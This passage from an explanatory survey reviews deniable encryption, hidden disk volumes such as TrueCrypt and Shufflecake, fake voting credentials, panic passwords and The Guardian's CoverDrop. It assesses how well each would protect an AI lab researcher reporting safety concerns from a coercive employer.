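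The bound of Bendlin and colleagues does not apply here because the recipient surrenders what looks like a normal key and keeps the faking key. Without the faking key, the coercer cannot alter the private key to support further lies. But the coercer can ask for the faking key, and Bendlin and colleagues say they cannot guarantee deniability against a coercer who insists on the secrets used for faking. O'Neill and colleagues reply that people who claim to have used the normal algorithms can also claim to have no such secrets, but an employer can refuse to believe them.

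O'Neill and colleagues suggest making the normal algorithms the default, so that users can more believably claim to have used them. This creates a problem for insiders who report concerns, because in this design the recipient can lie about a message only if the sender encrypted it with the deniable algorithm. A journalist may have prepared his own keys carefully and still be unable to lie about a message from a researcher who used the default. The researcher would have to know about the deniable algorithm before she first contacted him, and then deny having known.

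O'Neill and colleagues also describe a version in which a central authority issues private keys to recipients. A coerced recipient asks the authority for a false key, so he never has to explain how he generated his keys. This could help if the authority is in another country, beyond the coercer's reach. But the authority's master key can generate everyone's private keys, which makes the authority worth coercing.

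Despite these weaknesses, this is probably the most usable protection for both sender and recipient. If the decoy is chosen in advance, it can protect reports of any length with fixed-size keys, and O'Neill and colleagues consider it "potentially usable in practice".

### When the two people tell different stories

Suppose the researcher says she wrote PASS, while the journalist, questioned separately, says he received FAIL. He might be telling the truth to protect himself, or they may never have had a chance to agree on a story. Ordinary definitions of deniability for both people don't cover this case, because they apply only when the two tell the same lie.

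Canetti, Park and Poburinnaya covered this case in 2020 with a property they call off-the-record deniability. Write tr(m) for the recorded exchange when the real message is m, s and r for the random strings that the sender and recipient really used, and s with subscript m for a false string supporting the claim that the message was m. The coercer must be unable to distinguish

$$(\mathrm{tr}(m), s, r_{m'}) \approx (\mathrm{tr}(m'), s_m, r) \approx (\mathrm{tr}(m''), s_m, r_{m'}).$$

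In each case, the sender claims m and the recipient claims m′. Either the sender is honest, the recipient is honest, or both are lying to hide a third message m″. If m = PASS and m′ = FAIL, the employer knows that at least one is lying, but the ciphertexts and the surrendered strings do not help it determine who.

Their protocol was the first to achieve this and the first to protect both people without a separate set of deniable algorithms. It takes three messages and relies on six obfuscated programs that all users share. Three programs produce the messages, one decrypts, and two generate false strings. Applying the Sahai–Waters technique separately to each part of an ordinary encryption scheme would produce a two-message scheme of the kind that Bendlin and colleagues ruled out.

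The accumulating attack needs a supply of related exchanges that the recipient's string can decrypt, so the protocol ties its messages tightly together:

1. The sender's first message is a kind of fingerprint of her random string and the real message.
2. The recipient replies with a fingerprint of his own random string and her first message.
3. The sender encrypts the real message together with both fingerprints.

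The programs give no output unless the strings match the fingerprints, which blocks most attempts to build related exchanges. One method still works against any three-message scheme of this type. It produces a series of exchanges that differ only in the third message. The protocol therefore hides a counter in each third message and each false string, and the decryption program compares the counters so that an attacker who works through the series does not expose the original lie.

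Users must trust whoever runs the setup, since anyone who kept a copy of the keys hidden inside the programs could tell false strings from real ones. The protocol also uses obfuscation throughout, so it is even further from practical use than the Sahai–Waters scheme.

Even a working version would protect less than readers might expect from the formula. If the journalist produces a detailed account of a failed test that only four people knew about, the employer will believe him even if the ciphertext can also be decrypted to a different message.

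### Denying whom she contacted

All of these schemes let the researcher lie about what she wrote, but in most of them she still has to reveal whose public key she used, which an employer may care about more. An and Zhang's dual-deniable encryption lets her lie about both, so a report to a regulator can look like a dinner invitation to an old colleague.

The main construction is a row of n short ciphertexts. It starts with a random number of meaningless ones, followed by the report, encrypted under the regulator's key, and then the invitation, encrypted under the colleague's. Random messages encrypted under either key fill the remaining places. Each recipient reads the first ciphertext that decrypts properly with their own key. Under coercion, the researcher claims that the report is another meaningless ciphertext, which makes the invitation look like the real message. If the employer asks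 the colleague to decrypt the row, the colleague gets the invitation.

With n ciphertexts, the coercer's advantage is about 1/(n − 1), so using 101 reduces it to about 1%. Another version needs only two ciphertexts and makes the advantage negligible, but it relies on separate honest and deniable algorithms. An and Zhang also prove that the Sahai–Waters scheme already had this property. In both of their own constructions, the researcher has to choose the decoy message and the decoy recipient when she encrypts.

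Dual deniability can help only if the ciphertext is sent in a way that doesn't reveal its destination, for example through a public board that many people read. A network log showing a connection to the regulator's server would contradict the insider's story. The regulator's own key would also open the report, so the regulator must be out of the coercer's reach.

### Coercers who ask again

Under the definitions behind these schemes, the coercer can collect secrets only once. In the Sahai–Waters scheme, the coercer gains little by demanding them again, because the researcher can repeat the same false strings. Decoys prepared in advance, however, can run out, as in the coercion game of *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation*.

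The user in that game hides the real computation and its decoys in the pixels of an image and sends it to a cloud service for processing. The coercer checks the result of each decoy she reveals against the processed image. This check succeeds for both decoys and real computations, so the coercer cannot use it to tell them apart. When she says there are no more, the coercer must decide whether to believe her. The paper proves that the image is no help at all in this decision, provided that the bits of the real computation, the decoys and the filler all follow the same statistical pattern. Real data often have a different pattern, in which case the guarantee does not fully hold.

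The coercer can still work out how much the image could hold. An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 usable positions, enough for 3,072 computations with 16-bit inputs. A user who stops after three decoys gives the coercer no reason to think she has finished, and the paper accepts that the coercer may keep pressing her.

The model also assumes that the coercer and the cloud provider do not share information. This assumption fails when an AI lab questions a researcher about a job she ran on the lab's own servers, because the lab is both the coercer and the provider.

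## Hidden volumes on a seized computer or phone

The image in that game resembles an encrypted disk, where real data, decoys and filler also share a fixed amount of space and look alike. Decoy keys reached ordinary users through disk encryption. In the late 1990s, programmers began building software that opens one set of files with one password and a different set with another. It protects files on a device, such as a researcher's test logs or drafts of a safety report, but not messages in transit. The cryptography is much simpler than in the schemes for senders and recipients, because the same person encrypts and decrypts the files.

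### How one disk opens in two ways

Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, created one of the first of these programs, Rubberhose, with Suelette Dreyfus and Ralf-Philipp Weinmann. The name refers to beating a password out of someone with a rubber hose. *Rubber-hose proof (cryptographically deniable) file-systems* (Assange, 1997) describes a disk with several "aspects", each with its own password. An owner under pressure gives up the password to a harmless aspect. *Re: Speaking of rubber hoses* (Assange, 1997) gives the example of a disk that holds both missile launch codes and love letters from an affair. The love letters make a good decoy because they explain why someone would encrypt the disk.

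Rubberhose divides the disk into at most about a thousand equal pieces. Each aspect has an encrypted map of the pieces it occupies, and the original design had room for eight maps by default. Random noise fills the unused slots, and an encrypted map looks like noise, so nobody can count the aspects without all the passwords. Each aspect also appears to be as large as the whole disk, so a coercer who opens the love letters sees a large disk with a few files on it and can't tell whether the rest is free.

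TrueCrypt, released in 2004, brought the idea to a much larger public with a simpler layout. It allows one outer volume and at most one hidden volume, an encrypted storage area inside the outer one. Its developers stopped work in 2014, but VeraCrypt, a compatible successor, keeps most of the design. *Shufflecake* (Anzuoni and Gagliardoni, 2023) explains that TrueCrypt begins by filling the whole area with random data, whether or not the user wants a hidden volume.

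| Part of the storage area | Without a hidden volume | With a hidden volume | What a coercer with the outer password sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer header | Keys to the outer volume | Keys to the outer volume | The keys |
| Second header slot | Random data | Encrypted keys to the hidden volume | Random-looking data |
| Start of the file area | Decoy files | Decoy files | The decoy files |
| Rest of the file area | Random data | Encrypted hidden files | Random-looking data |

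The outer password unlocks the outer header and the hidden password unlocks the second one. The last column is the same in both cases, so the owner can say she never created a hidden volume.

The outer volume must keep its full apparent size, because a smaller one would show that something occupies the rest. New files added to it can therefore overwrite the hidden ones. Rubberhose has the same weakness, since software given only the decoy password can't detect which pieces to avoid. The owner needs recent files in the decoy to make it believable, but adding them with only the decoy open may destroy what she is hiding.

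Anzuoni and Gagliardoni apply much the same test of deniability as the 1997 paper, with a disk in place of a ciphertext. The coercer receives one copy of the disk and every decoy password, and must do only negligibly better than chance at telling whether there is also a hidden volume. They prove that their program, Shufflecake, passes this test if its ciphers behave like random functions. The coercer then has to guess the hidden volume's password or one of its three keys. If each consists of 128 random bits, n guesses succeed with probability at most 4n/2¹²⁸. A trillion guesses a second for a year would leave the chance below one in a billion billion. A password that someone can remember is usually much easier to guess than 128 random bits.

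### Traces outside the hidden volume

The proof covers only the storage area. Czeskis, St. Hilaire and colleagues examined the rest of the computer in *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems* (2008). They ran TrueCrypt 5.1a on Windows Vista and assumed a weak coercer who gets a single copy of the disk. They opened a hidden volume, worked on documents in it as an ordinary user might, closed it and looked for traces elsewhere on the computer, without trying to break the encryption.

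Windows automatically created shortcuts to recently opened documents. Each shortcut recorded the document's name and dates and the serial number of the volume that held it. A border officer could ask the owner to open all her volumes, then compare their serial numbers with those in the shortcuts. If a shortcut pointed to a volume she had not opened, the officer would know she was withholding one, even if the document's name was innocuous.

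Microsoft Word kept recovery copies on the ordinary part of the disk and deleted them without erasing their contents. The team edited seven copies of the US Declaration of Independence and then recovered most of them in full with a free tool. Half were still recoverable after a restart. Google Desktop, a search program, stored successive versions of a hidden document, which still came up in a search after the hidden volume was closed.

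To defeat a hidden volume's deniability, a coercer needs only good evidence that the volume exists. If a researcher has said that her laptop holds only recipes, a shortcut named after a failed safety test is enough to discredit her claim, even if nobody can open the file it points to.

The software in these tests is long out of date, but the problem remains. Anzuoni and Gagliardoni mention system logs, search indexes and document previews among the traces an operating system can leave, and call it an "almost hopeless task" to customise one so that it leaves none.

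TrueCrypt 6.0, released in July 2008, addressed the problem in another way, by putting a complete second operating system inside a hidden volume. The password entered at start-up determines which system runs. The decoy system never has access to the hidden files, so it cannot record anything about them. Czeskis and colleagues had recommended this approach but did not test the new version. One of them, Schneier (2008), wrote in *TrueCrypt's Deniable File System* that he "wouldn't trust it", although he acknowledged that they had no attack on it.

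A hidden operating system also needs a convincing decoy. According to VeraCrypt's *Hidden Operating System*, the program that starts the computer is visible on the disk, and the decoy system provides an explanation for it. The owner must use the decoy regularly, or it may undermine their story. An employer could compare the decoy's activity with its own records. If the office network logged the laptop on Tuesday afternoon but the decoy has no record of running that day, the laptop was probably running another system.

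### Comparing copies of the same disk

Czeskis and colleagues distinguish a coercer who copies a disk once from border guards who copy it at every crossing and secret police who copy it every day. TrueCrypt's hidden volumes were meant to withstand only a single copy. Suppose an employer copies a researcher's disk in March and again in June, and she works on a hidden report in between. Her decoy password opens the outer volume on both copies, but thousands of blocks in the supposedly free space have changed. TrueCrypt never rewrites space that is really free, so she has no innocent explanation for the changes. *A Multiple Snapshot Attack on Deniable Storage Systems* (Fredrickson and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits this multi-snapshot problem and detects larger hidden volumes with few false alarms.

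One seizure may be enough to reveal a hidden volume if the device uses flash memory, as phones and most laptops now do. Flash storage usually writes the new version of a block somewhere else and marks the old one as unused, so earlier versions can survive for a while. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) concludes that designs for magnetic disks cannot practically be used on solid-state drives without changes.

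Phones have the same weakness. In *The Block-based Mobile PDE Systems Are Not Secure*, Chen, Chen and Shi attacked deniable phone encryption that, like TrueCrypt, works above the software that manages the flash memory. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FSPDE*, propose a "full-stack" design for mobile devices instead. Protection at the lowest level ties a design to particular manufacturers' hardware, a practical drawback that Anzuoni and Gagliardoni point out for drives.

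They also doubt that this kind of evidence would often satisfy a court. They know of no conviction that rested on it and cite cases in which TrueCrypt alone was enough for an acquittal. An employer, however, can dismiss someone on much weaker evidence.

HIVE, introduced in *Toward Robust Hidden Volumes using Write-Only Oblivious RAM* (Blass, Mayberry and colleagues, 2014), was the first design to address the problem with a proof. It adapts oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which parts of a memory someone is using. Whenever the user saves something, HIVE rewrites several randomly chosen blocks, whichever volume the data belong to. The changes between two copies of the disk then look the same with or without a hidden volume. Full oblivious RAM also hides reads, but its work per operation must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the disk's size. HIVE avoids this extra work by hiding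 only writes, which assumes that reading a file leaves no mark on the disk. Anzuoni and Gagliardoni question this assumption for modern solid-state drives, which may store traces of reads in undocumented memory.

The two teams also disagree about whether HIVE is practical. Blass and colleagues describe its overhead as low, but Anzuoni and Gagliardoni put the slowdown at roughly 200 times. At that rate, a file that normally takes four seconds to save would take more than 13 minutes.

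| Design | Withstands several copies | Effect on speed | Disk space lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeraCrypt | No | About the same as ordinary disk encryption | Little, but the outer volume can't safely grow |
| HIVE | Yes | About 200 times slower | 50% |
| DetWoORAM | Yes | Reads 2.5 times slower, writes 10–14 times | 75% |
| Shufflecake (2023) | No | About 30% slower | Under 1% |

Shufflecake is a free program for Linux that revives much of Rubberhose's design. It scatters up to 15 volumes across a disk in one-megabyte slices. Each password opens one volume and all the less secret ones, so the owner can give up the password to a mildly embarrassing volume and keep a more secret one hidden. The 2023 version was as vulnerable as TrueCrypt to someone who copies the disk at several different times, but Anzuoni and Gagliardoni sketched some possible remedies.

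The simplest way to disguise changes to a hidden volume is to overwrite randomly chosen free blocks with fresh noise, so that free space changes too. This fails if an examiner has enough copies of the disk. Suppose the software refreshes half of the free blocks each day, and the hidden volume contains an index that changes every day. A free block has about a one-in-a-billion chance of changing on 30 days in a row. A one-terabyte disk has about 270 million blocks, so probably none would do so by chance. An employer with a month of daily copies would therefore find the index.

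A better disguise would imitate real activity in the free space. But the coercer could then count the patterns of activity and compare that count with the number of passwords received. To prevent that, the software would have to make every disk look as if all 15 volumes were in use.

Shufflecake still had none of this in June 2026, when the project released version 0.6.0 and still described the software as experimental. According to Shufflecake's *News Archive*, a "Lite" version became the default in September 2024. The 2023 paper had proposed Lite as a faster version that copes better with crashes but cannot refresh blocks, and so has no prospect of protecting hidden volumes from someone who copies the disk at several different times. The project still plans a component that simulates a user's activity in free space.

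*RCE-HVE* (Xing, Long and colleagues, 2025) addresses coercers who have several copies, and *PhantomCrypt* (Ahmad, Rass and Seyedi, 2026) hides both the existence of data and their contents. But VeraCrypt and Shufflecake, the two tools an ordinary user is most likely to find, remain vulnerable.

### The last key

Even with a perfect hidden volume, an owner can't prove that she has given up every key once a coercer knows that the program supports decoys. Assange saw this as an advantage. In *Deniable Cryptography* (1998), he imagines interrogators who have obtained keys to 85% of a disk. Neither they nor the owner, whom he calls Alice, can prove whether the other 15% holds data or is free space. However much she reveals, they will suspect that she is holding something back. Assange concludes that she will keep her most sensitive key to herself, because giving it up gains her nothing lasting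 and may make things worse by convincing them that there are more secrets to find.

Assange extends the argument to groups. A member of a group that uses ordinary encryption can save herself by surrendering the group's secrets, but with Rubberhose she can't prove that she has done so, so betrayal gains her little. He admits that the member under interrogation "isn't in for a very nice time", but he thinks that members who don't expect to be in her position would all want the group to adopt such a system.

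Michael Graffam (1998) replied on the same mailing list, in *Re: Deniable Cryptography*, that people willing to beat Alice have no reason to care whether she has cooperated fully. He argued that they would keep beating her because each further day raises the chance that she breaks. He thought deniable encryption was useful only against "a more or less civil entity".

Assange and Graffam start from the same fact. Let p be the coercer's estimate of the probability that another key remains. The disk looks the same whether one does or not, so examining it leaves p where it was. Another round of pressure is worthwhile to the coercer if

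$$p \cdot v > c,$$

where v is what the round can be expected to yield if there is another key, and c is what it costs the coercer. Assange's point is that Alice cannot lower p by giving in. Graffam's is that if c is close to zero, almost any p is enough to continue. The outcome depends mainly on c, which the cryptography does not affect. It is high for a prosecutor who must persuade a judge and low for a secret police force. For an employer of at-will staff, another interview costs almost nothing.

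Choosing a program known for its decoys also raises p from the start. In *Rubber-hose resistance?*, Callas (2017) recalls asking a New Zealand customs agent about TrueCrypt. The agent said, "Oh, we just ask you for the second password." Callas compares the program to a suitcase whose maker advertises a false bottom. He objects that deniable encryption assumes an opponent who either doesn't know about the false bottom or will let the owner go without proof that she used it. Border officers can refuse entry to a foreigner without that proof.

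The agent's question is hardest on people who have no hidden volume. TrueCrypt allows only one, so someone who has it can end the questioning by opening it, but someone who never created one has no second password to give. At an AI lab, that could be a colleague who encrypted her tax returns. Czeskis and colleagues conclude that "deniability cuts both ways" after making the same point about an imagined human-rights worker.

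Anzuoni and Gagliardoni considered a "safeword", a password that proves there is nothing left to find. A Shufflecake user could create all 15 volumes the system allows and keep the last one's password as a safeword. But if safewords were possible, coercers would demand them from everyone, and users without one would be in danger. Anzuoni and Gagliardoni therefore advise against the feature and suggest removing the limit on volumes so that nobody can have a safeword. The Shufflecake project accepts that a torturer may then never know when to stop, but argues that uncertainty still helps where the prosecution has to prove its case, and that some people have secrets they value more than their lives.

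Assange's argument also assumes that the interrogators cannot recognise what they are looking for, but an employer investigating a leak often can. If a regulator's letter quotes a sentence from an internal test report, the employer wants to know who has that report. A researcher who opens the volume containing it has shown the employer everything it needs, whatever else is on the disk. She could therefore gain leniency by cooperating, which removes most of the protection Assange describes.

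### A laptop that the employer manages

An employer that manages a work laptop is closer to the secret police who copy a disk every day than to the border guards. TrueCrypt can keep an entire volume in a single file, and the employer's regular backup system may save a new version of that file whenever it changes. Those versions would show changes in the outer volume's free space, just as copies of the disk would. Czeskis and colleagues say that copies taken at short enough intervals make the existence of hidden files obvious.

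Another difficulty is that the software can be noticed. The Shufflecake project concedes that having its program on a computer will probably arouse suspicion. Many employers keep an inventory of the programs on their laptops, so a lab could ask about an unapproved encryption tool long before it suspected a leak. If a popular app gave every user this kind of storage, having the software would be less suspicious.

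A hidden volume has to be open while its owner works on it, and the operating system and any monitoring software with sufficient access can then read its files. Shufflecake's developers say it is "game over" if someone has put a keylogger on the machine, because the keylogger records the hidden password as the owner types it. HIVE would not help either, because it disguises changes on the disk but leaves the open files readable.

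Hidden volumes work best against a coercer who seizes a computer it has never managed, copies it only once and needs proof before it can punish anyone. Some police and border searches meet these conditions. A lab questioning a researcher about the laptop it issued to her may already have the report, its file name and the time she last edited it, which it can use to check her answers.

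## Fake credentials in coercion-resistant voting

A work laptop isn't designed to help a researcher hide files, and its logs may show that she is lying about them. Designers of online voting systems have studied an easier situation, in which the people who run a service build it to accept decoys. A voter under pressure gives the coercer a fake credential. The coercer can vote with it and the votes appear to go through, but the service silently leaves them out of the count. The voter casts her own vote at another time with her real credential.

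Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed using fake credentials to resist coercion in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005). Earlier schemes had tried to keep voters from proving how they voted, but a coercer could still forbid someone to vote, make her submit a random ballot, or take her private key and vote in her name. Deniable encryption would not have helped, because it fails against a coercer who speaks to the voter beforehand. The order not to vote is closest to what an AI lab might want from a researcher, which is never to report anything.

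### Casting and counting votes

When a voter registers, the registrar checks that she is eligible and gives her a credential, a long random string σ. Registration must happen in person, by post or through some other channel that the coercer cannot tap. The registrar then encrypts σ and publishes the ciphertext next to her name on the voter roll. A majority of the authorities that count the votes must cooperate to decrypt it.

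To vote for candidate c, she posts a ballot to a public board through an anonymous channel:

$$B = (E(c),\ E(\sigma),\ P).$$

Here E is encryption under the authorities' shared public key, and P is a set of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs show that c is on the list of candidates and that whoever posted the ballot knows what both ciphertexts contain. The ballot has no name or signature.

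To fake a credential, the voter picks another random string and claims it is σ. The coercer cannot check her claim because it cannot decrypt the roll. The board accepts ballots made with the fake string. If the coercer asks again, she gives the same string, so she does not run out of decoys.

After voting closes, the authorities count the ballots in five steps:

1. They discard ballots with invalid proofs.
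2. They compare the encrypted credentials with one another and keep only one ballot for each.
3. They shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining ballots, so that nobody can trace one back to the moment when someone posted it.
4. They shuffle the voter roll in the same way, compare each ballot's credential with the roll, and drop every ballot that has no match.
5. They decrypt the choices on the ballots that are left and add them up.

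They never decrypt a credential. To compare two, they divide one ciphertext by the other, raise the result to a secret random power z, and decrypt only that. The cipher allows this because

$$\left(\frac{E(\sigma_1)}{E(\sigma_2)}\right)^{z} = E\left(\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right)^{z}\right).$$

The result is 1 if the credentials match and a meaningless random number if they don't. The authorities also publish proofs of their work, so anyone can check that they did not drop real votes.

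### What the results still reveal

Everyone can see how many ballots the authorities dropped. If the coercer votes with the credential it received and the authorities drop exactly one ballot for having no match on the roll, a coercer who knows that nobody else used a fake credential can tell that its own was fake. The scheme therefore needs other people to cast invalid votes too, and Juels and colleagues suggest that voters, the authorities or outsiders could add them. In *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024) traced a weakness to the removal of ballots before the tally and found it in every system that follows the general structure of the 2005 scheme.

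The formal definition of coercion resistance takes the published result into account. A coin toss decides whether the targeted voter resists, by voting and handing over a fake credential, or gives in, by handing over the real one and not voting. The coercer sees the board, may cast votes of its own, and guesses which happened. An imaginary "ideal" coercer makes the same guess from the final totals alone. The scheme is coercion-resistant if the difference

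$$\left|\Pr[\text{coercer guesses right}] - \Pr[\text{ideal coercer guesses right}]\right|$$

is negligible.

A scheme can meet this definition and still leave a voter exposed, because the vote totals alone may reveal that she disobeyed. In one of the paper's examples, a coercer orders one person not to vote and knows that all hundred other voters will. If the total is 101, the coercer knows she voted. No voting scheme can prevent this. Protection depends on the coercer being unsure what everyone else will do, which is a reasonable assumption in a city but not in a group of five.

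### What counting cost in Civitas

Clarkson, Chong and Myers, in *Civitas* (2008), turned the scheme into working software of about 21,000 lines. They also removed the need to trust a single registrar by having several registration tellers each give the voter one share of her credential. She multiplies the shares together to form the credential. To make a fake, she replaces one share with a random number, and that share must come from a teller she knows the coercer does not control. Each teller also gives her a proof that its share is genuine, but she could have forged that proof with her own private key, so it convinces nobody else.

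Counting was slow because the authorities compare every ballot with every other ballot and then with every entry on the roll. For N ballots and V voters, that takes

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} + NV$$

comparisons. Clarkson and colleagues therefore divided voters into blocks, usually of 100, and counted each block separately. The table assumes that everyone votes once and nobody uses a fake credential.

| Voters | Comparisons in a single count | Comparisons in blocks of 100 |
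|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,950 | 14,950 |
| 10,000 | 150 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 million | 1.5 trillion | 150 million |

With four authorities, tallying a block of 100 voters took about 65 minutes, or 39 seconds per voter, and tallying 500 voters took about five hours. Clarkson and colleagues estimated the cost at 4 cents per voter on rented computers and at most $12 on purchased ones, at a time when an ordinary election cost $1 to $3 per voter. If every voter in a block also cast a fake vote, the number of comparisons would rise from 14,950 to 39,900. Blocks also reduce privacy, since each voter is hidden among only 100 people.

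Attempts to speed up the count can let a coercer tell real credentials from fake ones. One proposal replaced the comparisons with a calculation that turned each credential s into sᶻ, where z is a secret number. Clarkson and colleagues point out that a coercer could vote with s² as the credential and check whether any result was the square of one on the roll. If so, the s the voter had surrendered was almost certainly real. Araújo, Foulle and Traoré, in *A Practical and Secure Coercion-Resistant Scheme for Internet Voting*, also judged the 2005 scheme too slow for large elections.

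### Making fakes in a private booth

The 2005 paper says little about how ordinary people would obtain credentials. One answer is a smart card that holds real and fake credentials under different PINs, but a coercer can take the card. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) puts the credentials on paper instead. TRIP is the registration part of Votegral, a voting system from Bryan Ford's group at the Swiss university EPFL.

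A voter shows identification at a registration office and enters a booth with a kiosk and a supply of envelopes. For her real credential, the kiosk prints a first code, she picks an envelope and scans the code on it, and the kiosk prints the rest. For a fake, she scans an envelope first and the kiosk prints everything at once. She may make as many fakes as she likes, and she marks the envelopes to tell them apart later. On the way out, she shows an official any one of her credentials, real or fake.

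The order of printing matters because the codes record a zero-knowledge proof in three parts. The kiosk makes a commitment, the envelope supplies a random challenge, and the kiosk gives a response that has to fit both. If the kiosk commits before it reads the challenge, it has almost no chance of passing off a fake credential as real. If it reads the challenge first, it can work backwards to a commitment that fits. Real and fake credentials look the same once printed. The voter knows which is real because she watched the printing, but unless she filmed it, she cannot prove it to anyone.

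Printing a credential took at most 19.7 seconds, even on slow hardware. Paper is also cheap enough for voters to take several fakes. This matters because a coercer who knew how many credentials a voter had could demand them all, just as a coercer who knows that TrueCrypt allows a single hidden volume can demand the password to it.

TRIP requires secrecy during a single visit instead of on election day, and a voter can then use the same credential in several elections. According to a preliminary draft of the paper, the visit also gives voters a protected place to report coercion attempts. Votegral is still a research project. In 2026, the *Votegral* page of C4DT, an EPFL centre, listed it as actively supported by Ford's laboratory.

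### How well people used them

Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested the booth procedure on 150 people in a suburban park in Boston. They randomly assigned participants to five groups of 30. One group saw only real credentials. The other four also learned about fake ones, under the friendlier name "test credentials", and two of those groups used a kiosk set up to steal their real credential. Everyone received $20 to watch a video, register, cast a mock vote and fill in a survey.

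Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, 115 (96%) appeared to understand them by the end, and 92 chose to make at least one. When the researchers asked these 92 to vote with their real credential, 9 (10%) did not. One had thrown the real credential away. The other eight had marked theirs clearly, and it is not known what went wrong. The researchers suggest that some may have treated the researcher beside them as a coercer and used the fake on purpose. With so few people, the underlying error rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%.

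Of all 150 participants, 83% registered and voted correctly without help. In another study, the success rates for two earlier systems designed to resist coercion at polling stations were 60% and 50%. An internal document from the US standards agency NIST recommends a rate of 98%.

Using the wrong credential by mistake would be more serious in a reporting service than in an election. An election can tolerate some lost votes, but a safety report may be the only one about a particular test. The service also cannot warn the reporter of her mistake, because a coercer could look for the same warning.

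The Boston study was short, and nobody was under real pressure. Participants had to remember which credential was real for a few minutes, while an insider might need to remember for years. They also didn't have to lie to anyone, so the study didn't test Clarkson and colleagues' earlier warning that voters might find it hard to lie convincingly.

The dishonest kiosk kept the real credential for itself and printed a fake one in its place. Only 3 of the 30 people who used it without a warning told the researchers that something was wrong, compared with 14 of 30 after a video that explained the danger. Even the lower rate could protect an election, because a kiosk that cheated 50 voters would have only a 0.5% chance of going unreported if each had a 10% chance of reporting it. An insider who deals with a dishonest reporting service can't rely on other users' reports in this way and has to notice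 the problem herself.

### Passwords that signal duress

A reporting service would probably use ordinary logins instead of encrypted ballots. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), studied logins that let users secretly signal that they are under duress. Some burglar alarms have a panic code, which switches the alarm off like the normal code but also alerts the police. At a reporting service, a panic password could open a harmless account and warn the operator that someone was forcing the reporter to log in.

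Two passwords are enough against a burglar, who fails if the police receive even one silent alert. But a coercer who only needs to get into the real account once can make the user log in twice with different passwords, one of which has to be real. Locking the account after two different passwords would stop a robber at a cash machine, who soon has to leave. It would not stop a coercer who can wait, such as the employer in Clark and Hengartner's example who wants to influence an employee's vote.

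One scheme gives the user a practically endless supply of panic passwords. The real password consists of five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words signal duress. Any other input produces an error, which catches many typing mistakes. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 10²² combinations, so a coercer cannot try them all.

This works for voting because the service only has to confirm that it received a vote. A reporting service that lets an investigator write back has to show the user an inbox. If two panic passwords open the same false inbox, the coercer can recognise it as a decoy, so each password needs its own believable set of messages. Clark and Hengartner left the general problem unsolved. Inventing a new correspondence for every login that a lab's security staff might demand is much harder than inventing one dinner invitation.

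### Why reporting is harder to protect than voting

Fake credentials work only if the user has a moment of privacy from the coercer. Juels and colleagues assume that the coercer cannot interfere with registration, and Clark and Hengartner conclude that in serious cases people must set and reset panic passwords somewhere free from coercion. Otherwise the coercer can ignore the password and demand whatever the user needs to reset it.

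An insider who can meet a regulator in private could report her concerns at that meeting. A credential would therefore be useful mainly if she received it before she had anything to report, just as voters can register years before an election. Few employees would have a reason to get one that early on their own.

Registering with a reporting service could also incriminate an insider. A voter roll can list names openly because governments expect citizens to vote, so being on it isn't suspicious. But if a lab found one of its researchers on a reporting service's list, it would suspect her before it asked for a password. A fake credential would hide what she did with her registration, but not that she had registered. Fake credentials could therefore help only if people who never report anything also had a reason to register. Other designs also try to make using the channel look normal, including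 the messaging system in The Guardian's news app and the regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose for lab employees.

The 2005 scheme also assumes that the coercer does not continuously watch over the voter's shoulder or monitor her hard drive. Estonia's online elections similarly depend on the coercer's control being incomplete. Voters there can replace a coerced vote with a later one, but a coercer can prevent this by keeping the voter's identity card until voting ends. In Civitas, voters have to trust the device they vote on, because a compromised one could send the coercer both their credential and their choice. A laptop managed by an AI lab does not meet this condition, and an employer that had already watched a researcher log in to her real account would recognise a decoy.

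Another difficulty is that reports have visible consequences. An election publishes only totals, and Juels and colleagues exclude write-in candidates because a coercer could tell each voter to write in a unique string and then look for it in the results. A safety report is more like a write-in vote, because its wording or details can point to its author once a regulator repeats them. If only four people knew about a failed test, the employer is also in nearly the same position as the coercer who knows how everyone else will vote. Richter and Kusner's random audits would restore some of the uncertainty, but an audit focused on that test would remove it.

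Fake credentials rely on an authority that does not side with the coercer, which is the assumption least likely to hold inside a company. Clark and Hengartner assume a trustworthy server and admit that this is not always realistic. A user who doubts the server would want proof that it accepted her real vote and discarded the forced one, but a coercer could demand to see the same proof. The 2005 scheme and Civitas reduce the problem by dividing the work among several authorities, some of which the coercer may control. Civitas needs at least one of the authorities that count the votes to be honest.

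When an employer runs the hotline, it is both the authority and the coercer. It can see which password the researcher used, so a panic login would reveal that she has another account and feels threatened. An outside operator avoids this only if the employer cannot obtain its records. If the coercer is a government, one of its own regulators may be no safer than the company's hotline.

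## The Guardian's secure messaging and its cover traffic

Even an honest, independent operator of a reporting channel cannot protect an insider whose employer sees her connect to it. In June 2025, The Guardian released Secure Messaging, a tool within its ordinary news app that addresses this problem by making every reader's phone connect in the same way. The app regularly sends encrypted dummy messages, known as cover traffic, whether or not the reader ever writes to a journalist. When a reader does write, the real message replaces a dummy.

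The underlying system, CoverDrop, began as research at the University of Cambridge. In *CoverDrop*, Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues (2022) drew on two 2019 workshops with British news organisations and a survey of 24 outlets worldwide, only 12 of which offered sources an encrypted way to get in touch. They concluded that sources usually make first contact insecurely and switch to safer channels later, when it may be too late. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes the revised version that The Guardian first deployed in April 2025.

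### How a message reaches a journalist

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab has The Guardian's app on her own phone and uses it to tell a journalist about a failed safety test. Her message goes through five steps:

1. The app compresses her text and pads it to exactly 512 bytes, which usually leaves room for more than 800 characters. It adds a public key that it generated for her, so that the journalist can reply.
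2. The app encrypts this package with the journalist's public key. It then attaches a tag that identifies the journalist and encrypts everything again for a server called the CoverNode. Dummy messages have the same two layers and the same length, but an empty tag and meaningless contents.
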